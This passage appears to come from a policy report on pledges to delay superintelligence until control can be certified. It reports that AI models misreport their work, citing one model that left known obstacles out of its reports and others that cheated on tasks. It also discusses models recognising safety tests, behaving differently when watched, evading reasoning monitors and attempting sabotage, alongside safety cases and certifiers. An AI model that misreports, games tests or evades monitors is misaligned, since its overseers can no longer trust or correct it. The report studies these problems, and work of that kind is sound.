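The weakest of the three assumptions is that a system behaves the same way in trials and in use. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 could recognise alignment tests and often work out their exact purpose. Neo Research also found this ability in the Chinese models Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*.

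Apollo searched Astra's written reasoning for statements that it was in a test. It found them in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5 at the high setting. Because of these rates, and because it had only three days, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

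A clean test record is weaker evidence if the system can recognise tests. Suppose a system always behaves well when it recognises a test, and it recognises half of them. Only 1.5 million of three million clean trials then carry information about its behaviour elsewhere, and the 3/n bound on its failure rate doubles to two in a million. If it recognises 99.9% of tests, 3,000 informative trials remain and the bound rises to one in a thousand. If it recognises all of them, the trials give no bound. The testers can't tell which case they are in, because a model can recognise a test without writing that down.

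Nobody can simply correct for the effect, because it does not always run in the same direction. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task on which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 tended to cheat and added one line to tell the model that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The model's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. With the same line, the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days, chose the line because it had looked the most telling in earlier tests, and calls the result very tentative.

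OpenAI's researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen found the opposite. They compared how six models behaved on the barrier test in the table and in similar situations from anonymised records of real use. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the models respected barriers less often in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, although they mentioned being in a test in 57.0–83.7% of test runs and only 4.6–23.5% of real ones. This may be because the models often misjudged what the testers wanted. Runs that identified the right purpose succeeded 61.3% of the time, compared with 22.8% for runs that mistook the task for one about resisting malicious instructions. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could match tests to real cases only roughly, and that six models is a small sample.

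Models that did better on the test still tended to do better in real use, so the test helps a company compare two of its models. But if a pledge's release condition sets a maximum failure rate, whoever judges it has to know the actual rate in use, and Hsu and Arnesen's tests were off by up to 37 points.

### Reading the system's reasoning

A person or another model can check a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, for signs of misbehavior. This can reveal an intention that the final action hides, such as when a model deliberately does poor research that may look like an honest mistake.

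Monitoring a model's written reasoning works only while that reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer. OpenAI tested how well models can control their written reasoning by adding instructions about it to ordinary questions, such as to use only lowercase letters. When the reasoning was of similar length, GPT-5.5 followed the instruction in 1.7% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and Astra in 60.9%. Astra also wrote less reasoning and could do more without writing any. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute suggest that the length of task it can complete without written reasoning may have grown about tenfold.

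OpenAI says most of the loss in monitoring shows up when it pushes Astra to evade its monitors. When tuned to flag anything suspicious, monitors that saw both Astra's reasoning and its actions caught nearly all the sabotage OpenAI had instructed it to attempt. The company found no sign that Astra could hide complex reasoning inside innocent-looking text. It released the model because it judged that the gains in alignment outweighed the loss in monitoring.

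But the two judgements are linked. One of OpenAI's main pieces of evidence for better alignment is a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. A monitor assigned those flags by reading the models' reasoning. If Astra's reasoning is less revealing, the drop could be partly due to misbehaviour the monitor missed. The figures might still be roughly right, since Astra also did better in other tests that judged the models by their actions.

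In November, OpenAI's next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, showed more signs of recognising tests and was better at evading reasoning monitors in some tests, according to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Mint's *People must remain in control of future* reports that Altman expects monitorability and alignment to be the limiting factors on progress in the near term. OpenAI has said it will not let monitoring decline beyond a certain limit without new ways to demonstrate alignment.

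Other designs could make written reasoning even less useful. Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same network layers several times. OpenAI is confident that this design did not cause the change in Astra. Experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the method so far that people could not read their models' reasoning at all. Kokotajlo, the forecaster who endorsed the Canadian statement, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard.

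### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also study the numbers that pass between a model's layers, which could reveal states that the model never puts into words. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell from these numbers whether a prompt came from a test or from ordinary use. Given one prompt of each kind, the probe at the best layer would pick out the test more than 70% of the time in all six models studied, compared with 50% by guessing.

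Anthropic uses similar tools on its own models. An investigator examines a model's internal states during an audit, and a judge scores whether recognition of the test shaped something the model did. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that this happened in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. The paper criticizes Anthropic for not estimating whether the recognition made Mythos 5.2 behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that estimate, readers can't correct Anthropic's other results for this effect.

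Evidence from a model's internal activations would be valuable for a pledge, because a model may have less control over them than over its words. But researchers have to know what they are looking for. They can train a probe to spot test prompts because they have thousands of labelled examples. No one has labelled examples of a superintelligence planning to escape control, and a probe trained on a weaker model's plans might not recognise a stronger model's.

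### Safety cases

A safety case combines such evidence into a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. British regulators have required safety cases for offshore oil platforms since the 1990s, after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people. Altman proposed something similar for AI at the UN Security Council in September, saying developers should not train a system unless they could make a strong case that it would remain under human control, according to The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*.

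A developer might argue that a present-day coding model is safe because it lacks the skill to cause a disaster, because monitors would catch an attempt in time, or because it has no tendency to try. Lack of skill is usually the easiest to support, since a model that fails a hacking test probably can't hack well, unless it failed on purpose. That argument would not work for a superintelligence, which would outperform people at hacking and nearly everything else. The case for its safety would have to depend on monitoring and on the system's aims.

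A written safety case makes it easier for critics to find a weak premise, but it doesn't make that premise stronger. If a case needs five independent premises and each is 95% likely to be true, the chance that all five are true is only about 77%. A superintelligence, unlike an oil platform, might also behave differently when it is being inspected.

### From weaker systems to stronger ones

Altman's condition applies before training. OpenAI's earlier *AI progress and recommendations* (November 2025) said only that no one should "deploy" superintelligent systems without being able to align and control them. Under Altman's condition, the superintelligence would not yet exist to be tested, so all the experimental evidence would come from weaker models.

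That evidence might not carry over to stronger models. A weaker model may behave well partly because it has few ways to misbehave successfully, so its record does not show how it would behave if it had more. Stronger models are also better at detecting tests. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that this ability increases regularly with size in several families of open models, the largest with 70 billion parameters. OpenAI warns that a test environment one generation of models takes for real may look artificial to the next. Properties that evaluators rely on can also change quickly, as models' control over their written reasoning did between GPT-5.5 and Astra.

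Some evidence suggests that good behaviour can extend to situations a model did not train on. OpenAI built several of its tests after it had finished training Astra, and the model did better on them than its predecessor. But good behaviour carries over less reliably from one model to its successor. GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, though it was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports.

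A developer could build a better record by forecasting each new model's failure rates before training it and then publishing how accurate the forecasts were. Correct forecasts over several generations would give some reason to trust the next one. Past forecasts would be less helpful if the next step were much larger than the earlier ones. Pachocki wrote on OpenAI's site in September that he expects the systems of the next few years to bring capability jumps at least as large as those since 2023.

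### Whether proof is possible

Mathematical proof might avoid these difficulties because it does not depend on samples, but Alfonseca and colleagues argue that no general proof method can exist. They start from Alan Turing's result that no program can tell, for every possible program and input, whether that program will eventually stop or run for ever.

No program can always correctly answer whether a given program would harm people. Suppose one could. Take any program T, and build a new program that runs T and then, if T finishes, harms people. The new program causes harm exactly when T stops, so checking it for harm would reveal whether T stops, which Turing showed that no program can always do. Alfonseca and colleagues apply this to superintelligence by assuming that it could run any program and could harm people.

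They also cite Rice's theorem, which extends the result to any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. Superintelligence is such a property, so no general procedure could even tell whether a system has it. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) repeats the argument and adds, from Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, that for any sufficiently rich formal system, some AI could be safe without anyone being able to prove it within that system.

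The argument that containment is impossible does not apply to a checker that can answer "don't know", because such a checker does not have to decide about every possible program. It could approve only the systems it can prove safe and refuse all the others, including some that are safe. Alfonseca and colleagues define containment more ambitiously, as stopping a system when it would cause harm and allowing it to act otherwise. Keeping a machine switched off also prevents harm, but it prevents everything else the machine could have done.

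Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) develop the reply in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, arguing that engineers could construct an unlimited number of systems with guarantees by starting from parts with proven properties and combining them only in ways that preserve those properties. Ordinary neural networks already have the useful property of always finishing, because they perform a fixed number of steps for each output. In principle, someone could check every possible input to such a network, but in practice there are too many, since an input of only 1,000 bits, about 125 characters of plain text, has some 10^301 possible values. Melo and colleagues therefore suggest a filter, a second program that judges each output and replaces any it rejects with a safe default.

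Alfonseca and colleagues had already objected to approaches of this kind. Engineers can prove things about highly restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, but people want a superintelligence for problems like epidemics and poverty, for which it would take the state of the whole world as input. They concede that people use billions of unproven programs every day without disaster, and that computability theory cannot settle whether superintelligence could be safe in that practical sense. The theorem therefore rules out a universal test, but it does not show that every superintelligence would escape control.

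Melo and colleagues accept that writing the judge is the hard part. One line of code can check that a probability lies between 0 and 1. Checking that a new drug or an economic plan will not harm people requires the judge to predict effects that might take decades to appear, from a drug or plan that no human expert fully understands.

A release condition that someone could meet would therefore specify a particular design, the uses covered, the highest acceptable failure rate for each of the four properties, and what evidence would count if the system can tell when it is being tested.

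## Who would certify that control has been achieved

Even with a release condition that precise, someone would have to examine the evidence and declare it sufficient. To reassure a rival, the certifier would need the authority to judge, good access to the system, an income that did not depend on the answer, and some standing in both Washington and Beijing, and every candidate lacks at least one of these.

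### The developers

The companies that build the systems know them best, and they already issue something like certificates. OpenAI's own staff decided that GPT-6 Astra was safe enough to release.

A developer also has the most to lose from a finding that control has not been achieved. In early November Anthropic was preparing to sell shares in what could be the largest public offering ever, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. That week METR's researchers, after comparing the company's August risk report with its internal data, concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration" in its research. Anthropic may not have intended this, since researchers on both sides were unsure how to interpret much of the internal evidence, but anyone who read only the public version would have underestimated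 the acceleration.

The Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves, so Washington might accept an American developer's own certification that it can control its system, at least for domestic purposes. Beijing would have no reason to accept it, and American officials would dismiss DeepSeek's certification of its own system.

### Evaluators inside the laboratories

In September Amodei proposed that AI companies host embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with roughly the same access as its staff. Anthropic began with METR on 15 October. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They could not access customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's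 findings on risks, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may dispute in public. Other evaluators have weaker terms. For example, SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo's work is probably the closest any outsider has come to certifying control. Six of its staff will spend four months investigating whether training rewarded models for working covertly against their developer, whether strong tests can provoke such behaviour, whether models have tried it inside the company, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo may not publish what OpenAI's employees tell it unless the company formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who sets out the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat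 Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), approved of the four choices but argued that the terms fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised.

Access during development matters a great deal because a finished superintelligence would already have broken the pledge. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier.

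METR's work at Anthropic also shows how hard it is to publish a verdict that others can check. After about 11 weeks with internal data, its researchers concluded that the company was improving its models roughly twice as fast as a year earlier, in large part because of AI's own contribution. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the researchers could state their main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give other developers "a roadmap", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

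A rival government would want to see the evidence behind a certificate of control, but evidence about how a superintelligence works could help the rival build one. If the control method could be understood without a description of the system, the certifier could publish only the method, which everyone would benefit from copying.

In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it wants evaluators to hold no equity in the company they examine and not to depend on it financially or operationally. The evaluator METR is funded by donations and takes no fees, but the companies give it free use of their models, which it also relies on for its own research and engineering. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, reportedly turned down an offer from OpenAI of more than $5 billion. Anthropic and OpenAI also choose who reviews them. Companies choose their financial auditors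 too, but after the Enron accounting scandal Congress set up a board to inspect those auditors. There appears to be no such board for AI evaluators.

The US government accepts outside assessors in principle, since the White House Accord relies on them. For the Chinese government, a certificate from METR would be the judgment of an American organisation, chosen by an American company, about evidence that no Chinese official could see.

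### National institutes

A government could appoint its own experts instead. The Decoder reported that in June Amodei called for mandatory third-party tests and an agency able to block or withdraw dangerous models, as the Federal Aviation Administration does with aircraft. Neither Britain's AI Security Institute nor its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has such powers. Both depend largely on developers agreeing to let them test their models.

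The British institute has the larger budget and has published unflattering results about Astra, which is some evidence of independence. The US government might listen to it, though probably not if American agencies disagreed. The Chinese government would see it as an arm of a close American ally.

The American centre sits in the Commerce Department, whose job includes promoting American industry. When the department renamed and refocused the centre in June 2025, it told the centre to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. A few months later the centre rated DeepSeek's models as less capable and less secure than American ones. That evaluation may well have been accurate, but Chinese officials are unlikely to regard the centre as neutral. American officials would have the same doubt about the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of Chinese universities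 and laboratories launched in February 2025.

### The UN's scientific panel

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI can claim to represent more of the world than any other candidate. The UN General Assembly appointed its 40 members, who come from every region and serve in a personal capacity until February 2029. UN staff provide support but do not direct the science, and no UN body approves the findings. However, the panel's job is to review existing research. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) calls for one annual summary, "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", with thematic briefs as needed. Members have no right to inspect a company's models, and their remit excludes military AI.

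The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, in September 2026. The brief examines the Hugging Face attack and defines loss of control as a situation in which people "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous system. The panel found that stopping this incident did not show that people can reliably control AI agents even today. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it refused to treat uncertainty about one as evidence that the systems will stay controllable. Under a conditional pledge, that position would keep the restraint in force.

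The panel might never agree that people can control a superintelligence, because a finding about a system nobody has built would be an extrapolation. The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks* reports that in September the panel's co-chair, Bengio, distinguished what scientists know about the risks from what they can only plausibly extrapolate, where they still disagree. In July he said that science "currently cannot guarantee" that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

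In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) complain of the panel's "structural opacity" and argue that its brief treated an ordinary failure of corporate oversight as a puzzle about the model. The panel partly anticipated this argument, since it named neglected cybersecurity as the immediate lesson. But the objection still matters for certification, because a control method that works at a careful company may fail at a careless one, and assessing the model alone would miss this.

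The panel members' outside ties are another weakness. One member, Joelle Barral, is an executive at Google DeepMind. Ukraine objected to the Russian nominee, who it said manages a leading state-owned bank, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Britain urged the members to publish rules for handling differences of opinion, and a certifier would need such rules too.

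The UN General Assembly created the panel without a vote in August 2025, but the United States demanded a vote on its members and lost by 117 to 2, with only Paraguay on its side. China and Russia voted in favour, Newsday reported. The American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, called the panel a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate and said the United States would "not cede authority over AI to international bodies" open to authoritarian influence, according to Inquirer. The panel's verdict would therefore probably carry more weight in China than in the United States, though China's vote does not commit it to obey a finding about a Chinese laboratory. China gave up little by supporting an advisory body, and its delegate asked the panel to make capacity-building a core issue.

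### An agency for AI

Støre compared the institution proposed in the leaders' call to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), Anews reported. Unlike the scientific panel, the IAEA has inspectors with treaty rights, its own laboratories and a regular budget funded by member states. The United States pays the largest share, about a quarter. A board of 35 governments votes on whether a state has broken its obligations.

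But IAEA inspectors have the narrower job of measuring uranium and plutonium to check whether a state has diverted any to weapons. Nobody asks them to certify that a weapon is under control. An AI agency could borrow their methods to count chips and monitor data centres. To judge whether people control a superintelligence, it would also need researchers as good as those in the laboratories, which pay far more than the UN does.

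An international certifier would also take time to set up. President Eisenhower proposed the International Atomic Energy Agency in December 1953, and its statute took effect in July 1957. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has welcomed the leaders' proposal, Hindustan Times reported, but governments have yet to negotiate any of the details. Lovelace's statement suggests that the present American government would refuse to join. China prefers a World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang proposed in July 2025, but Washington would distrust a certifier built on that plan.

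A government can reject even a respected agency's findings and act on its own assessment. On 7 March 2003 the IAEA's director, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the UN Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence of a revived Iraqi nuclear weapons programme. Vice President Dick Cheney said publicly that ElBaradei was wrong, and the United States invaded within two weeks. American investigators later confirmed that the programme had not restarted.

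### When two certifiers disagree

Anthropic and METR disagreed in November about a threshold in the company's own policy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. METR's Ajeya Cotra, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thought the company had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". McCandlish said many of METR's conclusions matched his own and promised a report on where Anthropic stood against its policy. METR could publish its disagreement, but Anthropic still decided how to respond.

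Aviation shows how two governments handle a dispute over certification. China's regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on 11 March 2019, the day after the plane's second fatal crash. The US FAA, which had let Boeing employees do part of the original certification, maintained that the plane was airworthy and did not ground it until 13 March. The FAA cleared the redesigned plane in November 2020, but Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with it until January 2023. The two regulators could differ for years because each controlled only its own airspace.

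That solution would not work for superintelligence if a system built in one country can harm people everywhere. Suppose an American and a Chinese certifier judge independently, and each would clear 10% of unsafe systems and 70% of safe ones. If construction requires approval from both, they clear 1% of unsafe systems and 49% of safe ones. If either approval is enough, those figures rise to 19% and 91%.

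If two countries made separate pledges, each with its own certifier, one certifier's approval would let a laboratory in that country proceed, and a reciprocity condition would then release the other country too. Requiring approval from both certifiers avoids this, but it gives each government a veto, which it could use to hold back a rival's safe system. A pledge should at least specify that the restraint stays in force while the certifiers disagree.

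### Five assessors and a vote

More assessors can help if they make different mistakes. The table gives the results for five assessors, each with a 10% chance of clearing an unsafe system and a 70% chance of clearing a safe one. If the assessors are independent, the chance that exactly k of them clear an unsafe system is C(5, k) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9⁵⁻ᵏ, where C(5, k) is the number of ways to choose k assessors from five. The chance that a simple majority clears it is the sum for k = 3, 4 and 5. For a safe system, 0.7 and 0.3 replace 0.1 and 0.9.

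| Approvals needed | Safe system cleared | Unsafe system cleared, independent errors | Unsafe system cleared, shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 99.8% | 41% | 28% |
| Three of five | 84% | 0.86% | 5.1% |
| Four of five | 53% | 0.046% | 5.0% |
| All five | 17% | 0.001% | 5.0% |

If certifiers' errors are independent, requiring them to be unanimous almost never clears an unsafe system, but it rejects five out of six safe ones. Requiring only a majority clears most safe systems and about one unsafe system in 117.

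The last column assumes that one unsafe system in 20 fools the method that all five assessors use, perhaps because it recognises their tests. Each assessor still clears 10% of unsafe systems overall, so none looks worse than before. But every rule except "any one" now lets through about 5% of unsafe systems. Unanimity loses nearly all its advantage and still rejects most safe systems.

This column is more realistic for the evaluators of 2026. METR works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. The assessors draw on a small body of shared research, and the developer controls much of the evidence they see. Adding a sixth assessor with the same tests would do little. An assessor who used a different method, such as examining the model's internal activations while the others test its behaviour, would help more, even if less accurate alone.

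The reliability of a favourable vote also depends on what share of candidate systems are safe. If half are, five independent assessors voting by majority clear about 98 safe systems for every unsafe one, just short of the 100 to 1 that a conditional pledge would need if a catastrophe were 100 times as bad as the benefits were good. With the shared blind spot, the ratio drops to 16 to 1. If only one system in a hundred is safe, a majority vote by independent assessors to clear a system is right about half the time.

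Repeated applications weaken the safeguard further. A company that submitted 20 unsafe designs to a panel of five independent assessors under majority voting would have about a 16% chance of getting at least one approved. A pledge could limit how often a developer may apply, or require the panel to count earlier rejections against a revised design.

### Consensus with nobody to declare it

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who had worked in Trump's White House, objected to the Statement on Superintelligence because of its condition of "broad scientific consensus". He said he would have stayed silent about a call never to build superintelligence, but could not see how existing research could continue under a rule of "until proven safe". He also thought enforcing it would take a global organisation with nearly unchecked power. Another participant replied that societies already ban unsafe technologies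 without centralising power. Mowshowitz, who collects the exchange in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, signed the statement but doubts anyone can ever prove a superintelligence safe, and expects at best to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

A survey could in principle measure consensus without a panel. For Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 published researchers about the chance that advanced AI would lead to human extinction or something as bad. Between 38% and 51% put it at 10% or more, depending on how the question was worded. A difference that large from wording alone would let either side dispute a close result. The respondents were experts in AI generally, and few worked on controlling very capable systems.

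Scientists have attached similar conditions to a technology before. In December 2015 the American, Chinese and British science academies held a summit in Washington on human gene editing. The organisers concluded that doctors should not edit embryos, eggs or sperm in ways that descendants would inherit "unless and until" researchers had resolved the safety questions and there was "broad societal consensus" on the proposed use.

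Experts later reassessed the safety condition. The organisers of the next summit, in Hong Kong in November 2018, judged the risks still too great for clinical trials. An international commission agreed in 2020 that the science was not ready, and the organisers of the London summit of 2023 called heritable editing "unacceptable at this time". Nobody appears to have ruled on the societal condition. The original summit had not assigned anyone to do so, and its statement did not specify whose society counted or how many people had to agree. In 2017 a committee of the US National Academies set out different criteria for trials, which called for continuing public participation instead of consensus.

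Just before the Hong Kong summit, the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to resist HIV. His small team had ignored both conditions, and most of the world learned of it after the twins were born. In December 2019, a Shenzhen court sentenced him to three years in prison. It found that he and his colleagues had forged ethics-review papers, and it confirmed the birth of a third child.

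The norm survived the breach. Scientists condemned the experiment, China made implanting edited embryos a crime, and no further births had come to light by the 2023 summit. Conditions can therefore discourage most people for years even when no one is appointed to certify that they have been met. But the academies could respond after the fact because the harm was limited to three children and their families. A government that feared losing control of a superintelligence could not count on that chance.

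### Public buy-in

The statement's other condition, "strong public buy-in", also has no one to certify it. The table lists the Future of Life Institute's poll alongside two others from 2025.

| Poll | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, autumn | About 2,000 American adults | How superhuman AI should be developed, if at all | 64% wanted it delayed until proven safe and controllable, or never built; 5% wanted fast, unregulated development |
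| Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, spring | About 3,100 American adults | Whether to keep safety rules even if AI develops more slowly | 80% chose rules; 9% chose speed |
| YouGov for ControlAI, January | About 2,300 British adults | Whether to outlaw "smarter-than-human" AI | 60% in favour |

The institute's 64% includes both people who would accept superintelligence once it is safe and people who would never accept it, so it does not show how many would consent if it were certified. The 5% is not the whole opposition, because about 31% gave neither answer. With 2,000 respondents, the sampling error on the 64% is about two percentage points. The wording is a bigger source of doubt, since few people will object to waiting until something is "proven safe". Campaigners also paid for two of the three polls. Even so, all three point the same way, and none suggests the public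 would consent to superintelligence now.

Public consent in one country is weak evidence of consent in another. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83% of Chinese respondents thought that AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. Ipsos warns that its Chinese sample is more urban, educated and connected than the general population, and the question was about everyday AI, not superintelligence. Still, if a pledge relied on polls to establish public consent, that condition could be met in China long before it was met in the United States.

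Britain's approval of mitochondrial donation shows that a state can get a ruling on both conditions when it names who decides. The technique replaces a mother's faulty mitochondria, the structures that supply a cell's energy, with a donor's, and a daughter passes the change to her own children. Britain's fertility regulator had expert panels review the safety evidence several times from 2011 and ran a public consultation. MPs then approved the technique by 382 votes to 128 in February 2015. The regulator now licenses clinics and approves each case, and in 2025 doctors reported eight births.

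A government could write the same sequence into its pledge, requiring the certifier to publish its finding and parliament to vote on it before the restraint ends. The vote would measure consent only in that country. A vote in China would not measure consent there, because the legislature does not reject government bills.

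## States that pledge while their companies pursue superintelligence

A state's permission to build superintelligence could depend on a certifier's finding and a vote in parliament, but companies are doing most of the building. They owned about 80% of the computing performance in Epoch AI's 2025 dataset of AI supercomputers, and no government appears to run a laboratory that competes with OpenAI or DeepSeek. An American president could promise that the United States will not build superintelligence and technically keep the promise while a company in California built it.

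### Companies that have named the goal

In January 2025 Sam Altman wrote on his blog that OpenAI was beginning to aim for "superintelligence in the true sense of the word". *Mark Zuckerberg Says Superintelligence is 'Now in Sight'* (Jackson, 2025) reports that Zuckerberg published a letter on 30 July claiming that superintelligence was "now in sight". He promised everyone a "personal superintelligence", which sounds more like a capable assistant than a machine beyond human control. *OpenAI Warns of 'Potentially Catastrophic' Superintelligence Risks* (Outlook Business) reports that Microsoft set up a superintelligence team in November 2025 under Mustafa Suleyman, who wants a "humanist" version that works "in service of" people. Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever co-founded in June 2024 after leaving OpenAI, announced "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence".

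Alibaba is the clearest example in China. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, told the company's cloud conference on 24 September 2025 that the ultimate goal was artificial superintelligence able to improve itself, and that human-level AI was only a stage on the way. Alibaba had already committed 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) to computing infrastructure over three years. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, spoke in 2024 only of reaching human-level general intelligence.

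Anthropic avoids the word "superintelligence". In October 2024 Amodei described the "powerful AI" he expected as smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields and running in millions of copies. Many drafters would call that superintelligence, so a pledge aimed at companies that say they seek superintelligence would miss Anthropic, one of the companies most likely to build it. A pledge might also come too late if Elon Musk is right that "unequivocal super intelligence has arrived", as he announced on 22 November 2026, according to Mint's *Elon Musk says ‘super intelligence has arrived’*.

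### Three scopes

A narrow pledge would cover the government's own laboratories, armed forces and intelligence agencies. A broader one would also cover work the government funds or assists, including through research grants, contracts, and land and power for data centres. The broadest would also oblige the state to stop private developers from building superintelligence. The table shows what each pledge would require under American, Chinese and EU law.

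| Scope | United States | China | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government's own projects | Presidential order to federal agencies | Orders from the State Council and the military leadership | EU bodies can bind themselves; each member state must bind its own military |
| Also public money and support | Contract terms, conditions on federal land and loans, spending limits set by Congress | Instructions to state funds, state banks and local governments | Conditions on EU research grants and on EU-backed data centres |
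| Also private developers | An Act of Congress | A new law or State Council regulation | An amendment to the AI Act, agreed by Parliament and member states |

A president could adopt the narrow pledge in a day, and a successor could revoke it as quickly. The pledge would stop little existing work, but it would rule out a secret government crash programme, which rivals have reason to fear. The EU could not make even this promise for its members' armies, because its treaties leave national security to each state.

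The United States has tried something like the middle scope with research on human embryos. Since 1996 Congress has barred federal money for research that destroys them, but has left privately funded research legal. In 1998 James Thomson of the University of Wisconsin isolated the first human embryonic stem cells with money from Geron, a biotechnology company, in a laboratory he kept apart from his federally funded work. Big AI developers have far more private money than Geron did, so withholding land and grid connections would probably hurt them more than withholding grants.

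The US government can also refuse to buy from an AI company. In February 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label that can shut a company out of defence work. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) called the designation legally dubious, and Anthropic was still fighting it in court in June. The company kept developing new models in the meantime.

Existing laws mostly apply too late to stop private developers from building superintelligence. China's 2023 rules on generative AI cover services offered to the public and exempt research that companies keep in-house. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can order a company to withdraw a dangerous general-purpose model from the market and impose large fines if it doesn't comply. The Act also requires developers to notify the Commission once they know a model's training will pass 10^25 FLOP, which may be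 before training ends, but it exempts research and development before a system reaches the market. The United States has no comparable statute, and the Sanders–Casar bill has not passed.

Beijing can also act without a specific law. In November 2020 regulators halted the share sale of Ant Group, Jack Ma's financial company, two days before trading was due to start. Chinese officials could presumably stop a training run the same way, but a foreign government would have trouble finding out that such an order had been given or withdrawn.

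### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the American government took two of the world's most capable models offline within hours. Anthropic had released them on 9 June, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Both used the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work.

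At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from two of its models, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company had less than 90 minutes to comply, according to Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models*. It could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everybody.

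Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice that a company now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. It had sent such letters fairly regularly to restrict chip exports to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Commerce cited two provisions, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. One concerns military-intelligence users from certain countries, including Russia and China, although the letter covered all foreigners. The other lets agencies impose interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

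It is doubtful that answering a foreigner's prompt counts as an export. Under Commerce's rules, releasing technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. But a Fable user receives neither the model's weights (the numbers that make it work) nor its source code, and the department wrote in 2016 that potential access alone is not a release. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought existing law did not cover it. Commerce would probably answer that foreign laboratories can copy much of a model's skill by training on its answers. Rozenshtein found the legal authority plausible for the weights, but the weights stay on Anthropic's servers when customers use the model.

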